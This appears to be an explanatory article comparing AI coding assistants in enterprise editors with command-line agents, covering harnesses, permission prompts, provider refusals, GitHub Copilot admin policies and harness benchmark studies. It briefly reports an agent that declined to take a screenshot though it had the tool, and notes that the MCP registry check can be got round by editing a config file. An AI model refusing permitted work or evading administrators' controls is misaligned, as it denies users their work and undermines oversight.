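# AI coding assistants in enterprise IDEs: permission limits, refusals and the gap with command-line agents

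## How a coding assistant works and where a request can be stopped

An AI coding assistant uses a large language model to help people write, change and test programs. Some assistants run inside an integrated development environment (IDE), the editor in which programmers write, run and debug code. GitHub Copilot in Microsoft's Visual Studio Code (VS Code) is a familiar example. Others are command-line agents, which a developer starts from a terminal. They read files, edit them and run commands in a loop. Anthropic's Claude Code is one of these, though it now runs in editors too.

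Developers who use the same model in their company's editor and in a terminal often complain that it seems weaker in the editor. The blog post *Claude Sonnet 4 in GitHub Copilot vs. Claude Code* (fbakkensen, 2025) described this for Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Code offered a large context and direct control over how long the model reasoned, while Copilot offered a smaller context, fewer controls and a curated set of tools. Those details are now dated, but the complaint persists partly because developers do not always get the tool they would pick. *Developers love Claude Code, but Microsoft's reach gives Copilot the enterprise edge* (Sawers, 2026) reports a survey in which Claude Code was the most-used coding tool overall, but Copilot kept an advantage inside large companies.

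### The model and the software around it

A model takes in text and produces text. The software around it, called the harness, provides everything else: instructions, tools, context handling and rules for stopping. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* uses "harness" for the layer that supplies tools and manages the model's context.

A tool call is a model's request that the harness do something, such as read a file or run a command. According to Google Cloud's *Agent mode overview*, the harness sends the developer's prompt to the model with a list of available tools, and the model replies with either an answer or a tool call. If the reply is a tool call, the harness checks whether the tool may run without the user's explicit permission. The list can be short. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a working harness whose main tools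 read, write, edit, list and find files, search their contents, fetch web pages and run shell commands.

The results of each call go into the context window, which holds the text a model can take into account at once and has a limit measured in tokens. The conversation, the project's standing instructions and the output of every command share that space. When it runs short, Claude Code condenses the conversation into a summary, which can drop detailed instructions from early on. In one configuration that Fan and colleagues tested, the harness did not condense the conversation, and a run that exceeded the window ended with an error.

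Agent mode lets an IDE assistant choose and carry out several steps itself, rather than only answer or suggest. It usually comes with permission prompts, which let the user allow or deny an action before the agent takes it. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) describe the typical case, in which the agent pauses midway through a task for permission to run a shell command and the developer approves or rejects it.

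### One small repair, step by step

Suppose a project has a function, `parse_date`, that turns text into dates, and a test that runs it on a file of sample dates. The test fails on `31/12/2026`. A developer asks the assistant to fix the failure.

1. The model requests a search for `parse_date`. The harness runs the search and returns the names of two files.
2. The model requests both files and finds that the function expects the month first. There is no month 31.
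3. The model requests an edit that puts the day first, and the harness changes the file.
4. The model requests a run of the test. Depending on the settings, a permission prompt appears.
5. The harness returns the output. The test now gets past `31/12/2026` and fails on a later sample, `2026-12-31`, which uses hyphens and puts the year first.
6. The model requests another edit, so that the function accepts both formats.
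7. The model requests a second run. The test passes, and the model writes a short report and stops.

Microsoft's *Understand tools in AI agents* describes much the same sequence for a failing test. Anthropic's version starts by running the tests. The order can differ because the model chooses it as it goes.

Without tools, the same model can only read and write text. The developer has to find the two files, paste them in, copy the suggested change back, run the test and paste the new error into the chat. The model's first suggestion may be identical to the edit from step 3, but the test will still fail, because the original fault hid the hyphenated date until somebody fixed that fault and ran the test again. A model that had seen the sample file might have anticipated the second format, but it could not have confirmed the repair. VS Code also offers intermediate levels of access. Microsoft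 lists an Ask agent that can search the workspace but neither changes code nor runs commands, a Plan agent that produces only a plan, and an Agent that can change code and run commands. A developer who leaves the editor on Ask and then tries the terminal will see the same model produce an unfinished repair in the editor and a finished one in the terminal.

### Where the task can stop

The repair can stop at the model and its provider, the harness and its current mode, the organisation's settings, or the machine and its network.

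Providers screen requests and replies for dangerous content, and Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three ways a request can fail this screening. The model may decline in ordinary prose. A classifier, a separate program that checks the reply as it streams, may cut the reply off and label it a refusal, with a category such as cyber harm. Or a validation check may reject the input with an error code. A classifier's refusal reaches the harness as a successful response, so a harness that checks only for errors can miss it. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, another Claude model will usually answer the same request, and developers can set up that retry in advance. Two products built on the same model could therefore behave differently because one retries and the other shows the refusal. Users do not always know which company is responsible for a block. In *How to turn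 this off?*, a thread on the forum of the AI code editor Cursor, a user who wanted to switch off a content filter was told that it belonged to the model's provider and that Cursor could not control it. A date parser should not trigger such a filter, but code that handles passwords or network scans might.

The harness has more points where a request can be stopped. According to *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), its designers must decide which tools exist, what permissions each one gets, where commands run and when a human must approve. Microsoft distinguishes three states for a tool. It is available if the editor, an extension or an outside server supplies it, enabled if the agent may choose it for this request, and approved only once the permission check allows that particular call. So the terminal tool in step 4 could be absent, switched off or waiting for the user's approval. Fan and colleagues'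 harness also rejects any file path outside the project folder and any edit to a file that the agent has not yet read. It returns these errors to the model as text so the model can try something else.

*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) compared components across five harnesses and found that the one handling confirmation, sandboxing and permissions varied most. The number of permission prompts can also vary by mode within a single product. In Claude Code's manual mode, the date repair could raise four prompts, two for edits and two for test runs. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead of the user, and the same repair might raise none. VS Code's settings range from default approvals to Autopilot, which approves tool calls automatically and continues until the task is done, according to Microsoft's *Using tools with agents*. GitHub measures the harness separately by comparing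 its own with the model provider's on the same model.

An employer can further restrict the assistant through managed settings, which users cannot loosen. For example, according to GitHub's *Agent management for enterprises*, a company can disable agent mode in the editor but keep chat. The developer then still sees a familiar chat panel and model name, but has to do steps 3 to 7 by hand.

The last place a request can be stopped is the machine itself. Suppose the test needs a time-zone package that the computer lacks, and the company's network blocks the download. The same rule would stop a person typing the command, because it isn't an AI setting. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) built environments like this, with restricted network access, read-only files and no administrator rights, and did not tell the agents about the limits. The agents encountered each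 limit only as a failed command. Some retried, some found another route and some gave up. To a developer, an agent that keeps retrying a blocked download looks a lot like a weak model.

### Four outcomes that look alike

Where a task stopped is a separate question from what happened there. Users tend to confuse four outcomes that call for different remedies.

| Outcome | In the date-parsing task | What might change it |
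|---|---|---|
| Missing tool | The assistant cannot run the test and hands over an untested edit | A different mode, harness or administrator setting |
| Denied action | The assistant requests a test run, and a person, a rule or the operating system blocks it | Permission, or access to the resource |
| Refusal | The model or its provider declines the request because of its content | A clearer request, or another model |
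| Ordinary mistake | The assistant runs the test, misreads the error and breaks a third date format | Another attempt, better instructions or a stronger model |

The on-screen message often doesn't show which part of the system stopped a request. In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Yan (2026) reconstructed 30 episodes from public reports about coding agents, and in three of them the software blocked something the user had clearly authorised. Some users of OpenAI's Codex desktop app had chosen full access and turned off approval questions, but the app still rejected deletions they had asked for and said only "blocked by policy". One user reverse-engineered the app and found that a saved setting for that machine, which the interface did not show, was overriding the visible one. Yan chose cases for their detail, so they show that this confusion happens but not how often.

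An agent's mistake can also look like a limit on what it can do. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 real editor and terminal sessions for moments when the developer pushed back. In one case, an agent declined to take a screenshot although it had Playwright, a browser-control tool that could do so. The developer would reasonably have concluded that the tool was missing.

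The same study's figures don't show whether moving a given model into an editor makes its code worse, though one seems to support the original complaint. Faulty code appeared in 22.89% of the problem episodes from editors and 8.49% of those from the command line. These are shares of recorded problems, so a low share of one kind can just reflect a high share of another. Violations of the developer's explicit constraints made up 49.49% of command-line episodes and 32.26% of editor episodes. The developers, products and dates also differed, and the logs did not allow a comparison by model.

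Ordinary software faults are common and belong to none of the four outcomes. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (2026) covers more than 3,800 user-reported bugs in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. The most frequent symptoms were errors from the model's programming interface (18.3%), terminal problems (14%) and failed commands (12.7%). According to Anthropic, Claude Code retries a temporary service failure up to ten times before showing an error. Software faults are also common in editors. In *How Developers Discuss Generative AI* (2026), a study of the VS Code community, bug fixing accounted for 49.1% of 169 validated issues and hallucination for 2.4%. People tend to report problems that a maintainer can fix, so these counts probably understate how often assistants write bad code. Still, they show that an interrupted session may have nothing to do with the model's ability or anyone's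 policy.

### Capability and reliability

When someone says an assistant "can't do this", they may mean that it never succeeds at the task or that it failed today. Capability is whether the assistant can ever do the task, and reliability is how often it does. The difference matters because a language model's output varies from run to run. GitHub's *Agent mode 101* warns that suggestions may differ even when the prompt and context are identical.

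*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) uses two measures of success over repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − *p*)^k and pass^k equals *p*^k. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time then has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts and a 34.3% chance of succeeding all three times.

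Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, score the consistency of an agent's outcomes on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is its success rate. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, one that succeeds 70% of the time scores only 0.16, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so consistency does not measure capability. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

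Chance alone can lead to the complaint that an editor assistant fails where a command-line agent succeeds. If both have a 70% success rate and a developer tries one task once in each, the command-line agent will succeed and the editor assistant fail in 21% of such trials (0.7 × 0.3). Repeating the task helps distinguish a missing tool from a chance mistake. An assistant with no terminal tool will fail to run the date test on every attempt, while one that made a mistake may get it right on the next.

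### From completion to agents, in editors and terminals

GitHub Copilot appeared in 2021 with inline completion, which suggested the rest of a line or function as the programmer typed. Chat followed, and programmers could ask longer questions about existing code. In December 2024, GitHub announced a context window of 64,000 tokens for Copilot Chat (*Copilot Chat now has a 64k context window with OpenAI GPT-4o*, 2024). Anthropic now lists one million for most of its current models. Orosz (2026) reports in *How 10 tech companies choose the next generation of dev tools* that the standard choice in mid-2024 was still a Copilot licence plus ChatGPT, and that by early 2026 almost every technology company seemed to be changing its tools. Agents had arrived in the meantime. Wu and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 31% of developers used agents and a smaller follow-up from April 2026 in which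 59% did.

Vendors now sell agents for both the editor and the command line. Anthropic says Claude Code uses the same loop and tools in the terminal and in its editor extensions. Microsoft's *Understand AI agents* explains that VS Code can host the Copilot, Claude and Codex harnesses. In February, GitHub (2026) described a release that lets developers manage local, background and cloud agents from the editor. In June, GitHub (2026) introduced larger context windows in both VS Code and Copilot's command-line version.

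The terminal can be an official option too. In a 2026 survey of nearly 600 people by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, Claude Code led enterprise adoption at 78%, compared with 56% for Copilot. Employers can restrict assistants in both the editor and the terminal. VS Code disables the Claude and Codex harnesses where a company applies Copilot's enterprise-managed settings. A company can also limit developers to approved MCP servers, which are programs that give an assistant extra tools or data through the Model Context Protocol. GitHub applies that list to Copilot in editors and on the command line.

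## What product documentation shows: the settings that limit an assistant

VS Code's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments* describes three ways a company can restrict GitHub Copilot in VS Code. Policies set on GitHub's website apply wherever a developer signs in and control which features and models the developer's account can use. Enterprise-managed settings are a file of rules that several Copilot programs read, including VS Code and Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent. Device policies apply only to VS Code, and only on computers that the company manages through tools such as Microsoft Intune.

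A developer who finds a feature missing often can't tell which setting removed it. VS Code's `Developer: Policy Diagnostics` command lists the values in force and where each one came from.

### Turning features and clients on or off

Until November 2025, every Copilot user had agent mode in the editor. GitHub then gave agent mode a separate policy from chat and left it on by default. VS Code also has a device policy for agent mode. Turning off the device policy disables the Agent option in the editor's list of agents and the separate Agents window, but leaves Ask mode available. Developers can still start an agent session by choosing a harness, such as Copilot, from a different menu, so VS Code's guide warns administrators not to treat the policy as a blanket restriction. GitHub's overview of agent controls is inconsistent, because it describes VS Code's local agents as outside GitHub's management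 but also describes the GitHub policy that turns agent mode off.

Copilot CLI has its own policy. According to GitHub's *Administering Copilot CLI for your enterprise*, policies for particular editors do not affect it. A company can therefore turn off agent mode in the editor and leave a full agent using the same models available in the terminal, or do the reverse. The Copilot desktop app has a third policy, which GitHub turned on everywhere by default. If an administrator has turned it off, developers who open the app see a notice that the administrator hasn't enabled it.

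Administrators also choose which models developers can use in the editor and in Copilot CLI. Developers can type `/model` in the CLI to see the list. Since January, according to GitHub (2026), the CLI has marked models disabled in the user's settings as "requires enablement" and offered to turn them on. However, enterprise policies don't cover outside models that developers use in the CLI with their own key.

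A company can set a default model and still let developers choose another. If the default is `auto`, Copilot selects a model for each new conversation. A developer who compares the editor with a terminal agent may therefore be comparing two different models without noticing. Developers can easily check this in the model picker, which marks the company's choice as "Org default".

A policy also controls web search. When GitHub (2024) extended search to individual subscribers, one of its example questions was about the latest release of Node.js. Without search, a model has to answer that from its training data, and the developer may get an outdated version number with no sign that a setting caused it. The policy does not affect Copilot's cloud agent, which runs on GitHub's servers and can reach the internet.

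Turning off preview features removes whatever GitHub and Microsoft still class as unfinished. This currently includes Copilot connectors, which link an agent to outside services, and VS Code's marketplace for agent customisations. Both are on by default, but once they have been turned off this way, developers can't turn them back on in their own settings, so they may read about a feature in the release notes and never find it in the editor.

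Some settings can disable the whole assistant. A company can keep VS Code's AI features off until the developer signs in with an account from an approved organisation. It can also require a minimum version of the editor, in which case chat shows the installed and required versions. A third setting makes Copilot download fresh rules every time it starts. VS Code blocks Copilot until the download succeeds, so a network fault can look like a broken assistant.

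### Restricting files, tools and commands

Content exclusion makes Copilot ignore certain files. According to GitHub, developers get no inline suggestions in those files, and chat does not use them in its answers. If a company excluded the file of sample dates in the `parse_date` example, chat could still suggest putting the day first, but it would have no access to the later sample that puts the year first.

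Content exclusion works differently across Copilot clients. As of late August 2026, GitHub's documentation listed it as unsupported in agent mode in VS Code and other editors. A few days later, *Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI* (2026) announced that GitHub had extended it to the terminal and the desktop app. Unless GitHub has since changed the editors too, an excluded file is now off limits to Copilot's terminal agent but not to its agent in the editor, the opposite of the usual complaint that the editor agent is more restricted. GitHub's page on administering the CLI still lists exclusions among the controls that don't apply there, so an administrator who relies on that page would wrongly conclude that the terminal agent can read excluded files.

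Employers can limit MCP servers in two ways. The older way is to combine a registry, the company's own catalogue of approved servers, with a "Registry only" policy that blocks all others. GitHub's *Copilot CLI supports custom registry based MCP allowlists* (2026) reports that this control reached the terminal in April. GitHub's *MCP private registry enforcement* still describes the control as a preview and recommends another method, because the registry check uses only a server's name or ID, and a user can get round it by editing a configuration file.

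The recommended method is the allowlist that GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) introduced in August. It identifies a remote server by its address and a local one by the exact command that starts it, so an approved command no longer matches if a developer adds one argument. If Copilot can't verify the configuration, it blocks the server. In recent versions of VS Code, the allowlist also overrides the registry, so a company's registry can list a server that VS Code won't let developers install or run.

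Another group of settings controls permission prompts. In bypass mode, also called "YOLO mode", an agent runs commands, opens files and fetches web pages without asking. Since June 2026, administrators have been able to forbid this mode in both VS Code and Copilot CLI, according to GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026). GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings* says that under the ban, the CLI ignores options such as `--yolo` and `--allow-all` and blocks the equivalent typed commands. VS Code turns off global auto-approval and keeps it off, and its permission menu marks the forbidden level "Disabled by policy".

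Even under the ban, Copilot can run some safe commands without prompting for approval, through a middle level called assisted permissions that a company has to disable separately. The names of the levels also change. In April, GitHub (2026) listed them for VS Code as Default, Bypass Approvals and Autopilot, while VS Code's current guide for administrators lists manual, assisted and allow-all for Copilot sessions.

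Finally, a company can require a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses that the agent's commands can reach. One option stops commands from automatically using development tools' caches and package registries. GitHub warns that this can make package downloads and builds fail, and a developer would see only a failed command. If the company requires a sandbox and a computer can't provide one, Copilot blocks both the model and its tools.

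### How conflicting rules combine

VS Code can receive managed settings from a device-management system, GitHub's server or a file on the computer. It ranks these sources in that order, with the developer's own settings last. For most settings, VS Code uses the value from the highest-ranked source that provides one. If a managed setting and a device policy cover the same control, VS Code uses the managed setting and doesn't merge the two.

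Permission rules from different sources accumulate. A deny rule blocks an operation, an ask rule requires the developer's approval for it, and an allow rule lets it run without a prompt. Deny rules take precedence over ask rules, which take precedence over allow rules. According to GitHub, a deny rule from any source blocks the operation for everyone the rule covers. An ask rule requires a new approval every time, even in bypass mode or when the developer has saved an earlier approval. If several sources have allow lists, an operation must be on all of them to run without a prompt.

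Suppose the device-management system allows `pytest` and `git status`, while GitHub's server allows `pytest` and `npm test`. Then only `pytest` runs without a prompt. If the server also denies `git push`, Copilot can't push code, even if the device-management system allows it.

Once any managed source defines a permission rule, every supported operation that matches no rule needs approval. An administrator who allows `pytest` to save developers a prompt might therefore unintentionally create new prompts for editing files. Matching is also literal, so a rule for commands that begin with `pytest` does not cover `python -m pytest`, which runs the same tests. Whether the developer sees a prompt could depend on which of the two commands the model writes.

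In VS Code, the Copilot harness enforces these rules, but the older Local harness, which Microsoft plans to remove by February 2027, does not. A policy that covers both harnesses can also work differently in each. For example, administrators can use a device policy to mark a tool as ineligible for automatic approval. In a Local session, the developer must then approve every call to that tool. In a Copilot session, the policy removes the allow-all level for the whole session, but assisted permissions can still approve the tool. VS Code's guide recommends that administrators test a policy by trying a harmless operation it should block, because a correct value in the diagnostics doesn't prove that every harness enforces the policy.

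The way settings are delivered can also leave two people with the same job and licence working under different rules. According to GitHub's *Configuring enterprise-managed settings*, changes to settings on GitHub's server reach developers within about an hour, but a settings file restricts only the machines that receive it.

Large companies often divide their GitHub accounts into several organisations under one enterprise, and a developer may hold a Copilot licence from more than one. If those organisations set different policies, the least restrictive one applies in most cases, according to GitHub, including for chat and agent mode in the editor, Copilot CLI, web search, preview features and MCP servers. The most restrictive policy applies to a few sensitive features, such as suggestions that match public code. If the licences come from separate enterprises, the most restrictive policy usually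 applies.

A developer might have licences from a payments organisation, which has turned agent mode off, and a tools organisation, which has left it on. That developer can use agent mode everywhere, including in the payments code. A colleague with a licence from only the payments organisation can't use it. A contractor with licences from two separate enterprises would lose agent mode if either one turned it off. MCP registries are an exception to the permissive rule because "Registry only" takes precedence over "Allow all". The developer could therefore gain agent mode from one organisation and lose MCP servers because of the other.

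Teams within an enterprise can have their own values for managed settings, but only for settings the enterprise has marked as open to change. If someone belongs to several teams, GitHub applies the least restrictive of those teams' values for each setting (GitHub, 2026).

A feature can also be missing because nobody decided whether to enable it. In November 2025, GitHub (2025) corrected a fault so that when an enterprise leaves a policy unconfigured, the policy defaults to disabled for its organisations. GitHub is now moving to two general policies that determine whether unconfigured features and models start on or off. The models policy is active, and GitHub plans to activate the features policy soon. Until then, a developer may assume that the security team banned a feature when nobody has looked at the setting.

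### Which controls reach which client

GitHub publishes a table showing which of nine policies apply to each of eight Copilot products. It warns that a product may have a feature even if the policy for that feature doesn't apply to it. The table below compares only VS Code and Copilot CLI, based on GitHub and VS Code documentation for each control.

| Control | VS Code | Copilot CLI |
|---|---|---|
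| Policy for agent mode in the editor | Applies, though other menus may still offer agent sessions | No effect |
| Allowed models | Applies | Applies, except to models that developers reach with their own keys |
| Content exclusion | Applies to suggestions and chat, but not to agent mode as of late August 2026 | Applies since September 2026 |
| MCP allowlist | Applies | Applies |
| Ban on bypass mode | Applies | Applies |
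| Required sandbox | Applies to Copilot harness sessions only | Applies |

The newer controls, which GitHub added in managed settings during 2026, mostly cover both the editor and the terminal. The older policies cover them less evenly. If an employer uses only the newer controls, Copilot should be fairly similar in both clients. The gap would be large at an employer that turned off agent mode in 2025 and never looked at the CLI.

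Administrators could forbid bypass mode in VS Code and the CLI from June, but Copilot for JetBrains editors did not receive consistent enterprise controls for permission modes, plugins and MCP servers until late August, according to GitHub (2026). A week later, GitHub (2026) made the Copilot harness generally available in JetBrains and said that it improved code quality. If that is right, some JetBrains users had been running the same models in a weaker harness.

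### Claude's agent under Copilot's rules

Claude Code is the usual comparison in complaints about Copilot, and VS Code can host a version of it. In February, GitHub (2026) added a preview of a Claude agent that runs on Anthropic's software kit and uses the developer's Copilot subscription. Managed settings turn off both this agent and Codex by default, because their harnesses can't enforce those settings as Copilot's own runtime does.

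Almost any managed setting has this effect, even one that restricts nothing, such as an empty list of deny rules or a sandbox setting with the value `false`. Developers can't get around the block by using their own Claude key. But the block applies only to the harness, so they can still choose a Claude model in a Copilot session if the company allows that model. The model then has the same name in the menu as in Claude Code, but the instructions, tools and context handling are Copilot's.

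Administrators have been able to exempt either harness since VS Code 1.147. VS Code's guide warns that an exempt harness runs without Copilot's managed controls on permissions, sandboxing, MCP servers and plugins. Administrators therefore have to choose between enforcing these controls and offering the other agents, at least inside the editor.

GitHub's list of clients that support managed settings covers Copilot's own products and doesn't include Claude Code running in a separate terminal. A company that wants to restrict it there needs some other control. If the company has none, its developers could find that Claude Code works in the terminal but has disappeared from the editor, because of a rule about harnesses rather than anything in the model.

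### Limits on context, tools and usage

Some limits come from the product rather than from an employer's settings. In June, GitHub introduced larger context windows of one million tokens. These windows and adjustable reasoning levels reached VS Code, Copilot CLI and the desktop app first. For a time, developers in other editors therefore had less context and less control than VS Code and command-line users had with the same model. In December 2024, context limits also differed between versions of VS Code. GitHub offered 128,000 tokens for GPT-4o in VS Code Insiders, the early-release version, while most Copilot clients had 64,000.

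The large window is optional and uses more AI credits, the units GitHub uses to meter Copilot. GitHub recommends the default window for everyday work. Two developers using the same model in the same client may therefore have very different amounts of context, and the one with less may have chosen it to save money.

VS Code also limits each chat request to 128 tools, according to *Use tools with agents*. A developer who connects several large MCP servers can exceed this limit and will see the error "Cannot have more than 128 tools per request". They can fix this by deselecting some tools or turning on a feature that manages large sets automatically. Microsoft recommends a small selection anyway, because it helps the agent choose well and leaves more room in the context window.

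Google's editor and command-line agent may differ more sharply. In *[Critical DX Issue] Antigravity IDE Hardcoded MCP Tool Limit (100)*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reported that the Antigravity editor rejected any MCP server with more than 100 tools, including one for Google Workspace with about 110. The user found that Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, could load servers with more than 300. This is one user's account, and Google may have changed the limit since. The reported gap comes from a limit in the editor, and the model plays no part in it.

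Some tools are available only in certain harnesses. VS Code offers computer use, which lets an agent operate desktop applications, in local Copilot sessions on macOS and Windows. The feature is unavailable in Claude or Codex sessions, on Linux or on remote machines.

A less visible difference is in how the shell, the program that runs typed commands, is set up. Many developers have a profile, a script that sets up their shell when it starts. In VS Code, a setting makes Copilot load the profile before each command, and it can also activate the project's Python environment. If the setting is off, the agent's commands may run without that setup. A command-line agent usually inherits the setup when a developer starts it from a working terminal. The same test could then pass in the terminal and fail in the editor because of a missing package, and the developer might well blame the assistant.

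VS Code also limits how many new sessions an agent can create in an hour and how many messages it can send to other sessions. This limit is experimental and on by default. It can affect large jobs that an agent divides among several sessions, but it does not interrupt work already in progress.

### The date repair under three configurations

Suppose the same model attempts the seven-step repair of `parse_date` in VS Code under three configurations, and makes the same choices each time.

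| Configuration | Where it first stops | What the developer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions only | Step 3, the first edit | A proposed change to apply and test by hand |
| Agent mode with approvals | Step 4, the first test run, or step 3 if edits also need approval | A permission prompt, and another at step 7, the second test run |
| Agent mode with broad permission | It doesn't stop before the end of step 7 | A finished repair and a short report |

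In the first configuration, the company has turned agent mode off, and the developer uses Ask mode. The developer has to apply the edit, run the test and report the hyphenated date to the model. With inline suggestions alone, the developer would also have to find the function.

In the second case, the company has forbidden bypass mode, and the developer works with manual approval. The agent waits at step 4 until someone answers. If the company has also turned off global auto-approval through the device policy, VS Code offers only one-time approvals, so the answer at step 4 does not carry over to step 7. A rule that allows the test command would remove both prompts, but it could add prompts for the two edits because it makes every unmatched operation need approval.

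With broad permission, the agent finds and fixes the second date format by itself, but managed rules can still stop it. An ask rule on the test command makes the agent request approval again before running the tests, and a deny rule blocks them. A list of permitted domains can also block the agent from looking up a date format on a website, even when the developer has selected the allow-all level.

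Copilot CLI would behave much the same in the second and third configurations. If the company bans bypass mode, a developer who starts the CLI with `--yolo` still gets the prompts. The first configuration has no close equivalent in the terminal, because the policy for agent mode doesn't apply to the CLI. To stop an agent there, the company would have to turn off the whole client.

Vendors' documentation does not show how many companies use any of these configurations, and the defaults are only weak evidence. Agent mode and the desktop app started out enabled, while a ban on bypass mode or a list of permitted MCP servers exists only if an administrator creates it. A company that never changed the settings would therefore have a fairly permissive Copilot, apart from features that stay off when unconfigured. However, large companies, where many of the complaints come from, are the most likely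 to have staff who change the defaults. GitHub's audit log records policy changes, but only for one enterprise at a time. Counting the restrictions across companies would require a survey of administrators or figures from GitHub.

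## Experiments that keep the model and change the harness

To test whether an assistant with everything switched on would still do worse in one harness than in another, researchers run one model in several harnesses on the same tasks. They compare pass rates, the share of tasks whose result passes the benchmark's tests. Vendors' documentation lists what a company can switch off, but it doesn't show how the harnesses compare.

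### Reports of large differences

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% in one harness and 57.8% in another. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) reports that the lower-scoring harness also used 65 times as many input tokens. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) found a wider range for GPT-5 on the same benchmark's leaderboard, from 33.9% in mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal harness, to 49.6% in OpenAI's Codex CLI. However, a leaderboard isn't a controlled experiment, so other settings may also have differed between those entries.

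Two experiments found differences of more than 20 percentage points between harnesses. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran eight models through six harnesses on 106 tasks, and the harnesses' average scores ranged from 52.4 to 76.2. Only 22 of the tasks were software engineering. The score multiplies task completion by another model's rating of how well the agent worked, so one badly handled error can lower both factors. Completion alone still ranged from 60.0% to 81.6%.

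The other experiment, *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026), used only coding tasks. It gave five harnesses 350 real GitHub issues in eight programming languages. With Qwen 3.6-flash, a small and cheap model, the harnesses solved between 38.6% and 66.0% of the issues. With the stronger GLM 5.1, they solved between 60.9% and 73.4%. Nine models in a single harness solved between 48.6% and 78.0%, so on these figures the harness can matter almost as much as the model.

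Both experiments ran each combination of model and harness only once. That is a serious weakness, because the same agent can get a noticeably different score the next time it runs.

### Why a rerun is the necessary control

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from real software projects. An unchanged agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. Much of the variation remained even at temperature zero, the setting that makes a model's choice of words as predictable as possible. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites their estimate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs and a 1-point improvement about 36.

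Results on individual tasks vary more between runs than the overall score does. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five identical runs of one agent, whose overall score averaged 67.28 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 0.94. Half of the 32 test points passed in some runs and failed in others, but the gains and losses mostly cancelled out in the total. A developer who tries one task once in the editor and once in the terminal has no other tasks to average over, so any difference between the two results may be run-to-run variation.

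A comparison of two harnesses also needs to measure how much the result varies between repeated runs of the same setup. Without that measurement, a 5-point gap could come from the harness or from chance. Vendors advertise smaller gaps than that. For example, Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, promoted its own harness by claiming a 2.4-point gain over Claude Code on the same model.

### Seven models in three harnesses

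Liu and Han (2026) added this control in *What Does a Harness Buy?*. They ran seven models in three harnesses that developers use: Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. Mini-SWE-agent gives the model one tool, the shell, and never condenses the conversation. Claude Code and OpenCode add tools for reading and editing files, send much longer instructions and condense the conversation when it grows too long.

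The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified. One set contained the 45 hardest, which human annotators had expected to take more than an hour each. The other contained 447 of the remaining tasks, 445 of which could be scored. All seven models attempted the hard set, and four attempted the larger one. Liu and Han reran every model in at least one harness, and five of them in all three.

Liu and Han also cut off internet access. In early runs with web access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models found the project's published fix online in 312 of 439 attempts. Of those 312, 96% passed, compared with 71% of the attempts that never used the network. Liu and Han discarded all these early runs because a harness with better search tools could have won by finding more published fixes. Older comparisons that allowed web access may have the same problem.

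The table below shows how many of the 45 hard tasks each model passed. Where a cell has several numbers, each is a separate run.

| Model | OpenCode | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 36, 37, 36 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27, 27 | 24, 23 | 21, 20 |
| HY4-Preview | 21, 24 | 23, 24 | 26, 24 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18, 18 | 22, 19 | 20, 18 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19 | 21, 23 | 22 |
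| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 14 (of 44) | 19 (of 43), 20 | 17, 18 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 11 | 11, 10 | 15, 13 |

No harness leads across all the models. Each comes first on two, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tie on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A gap between harnesses can also disappear on a rerun. With HY4-Preview, mini-SWE-agent passed five more tasks than OpenCode in the first run, a gap of 11 percentage points, but all three harnesses passed 24 tasks in the second.

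The larger set allows a more precise comparison: averaged over four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points (90% confidence interval −0.9 to +1.2). These two harnesses send the most and the least text with each step, so this seemingly large difference in design had almost no effect on the average pass rate. The results for single models are less certain. The data ruled out a difference of more than 5 points in either direction in eight of the twelve comparisons between two harnesses on one model.

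Liu and Han also counted flips, meaning tasks that pass in one run and fail in another. On the hard set, rerunning the same harness flipped 13% of tasks at the median, and swapping the harness also flipped 13%. Swapping the model flipped 26%. After a harness swap, a model edited about the same files as after a rerun, while a different model more often edited different files.

The flip rate also determines how large a gap a test can detect. At 13%, about six of 45 tasks flip. If each flip is equally likely to favour either harness, the net difference has a standard deviation of √6, or about 2.4 tasks, which is more than 5 percentage points. If all six flips favoured one harness, that would be only weak evidence, because chance would produce this about 3% of the time (2 × 0.5⁶). At this flip rate, a test on 45 tasks would detect a true gap of 13 points only about half the time. With 445 tasks,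 it would detect a gap of about 5 points four times in five.

Experiments still need a rerun even when they use more tasks. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's first run on the larger set, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent fell 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant gap that would have looked like a harness effect on its own. Over both runs together, the gap shrank to 1.8 points and was no longer significant.

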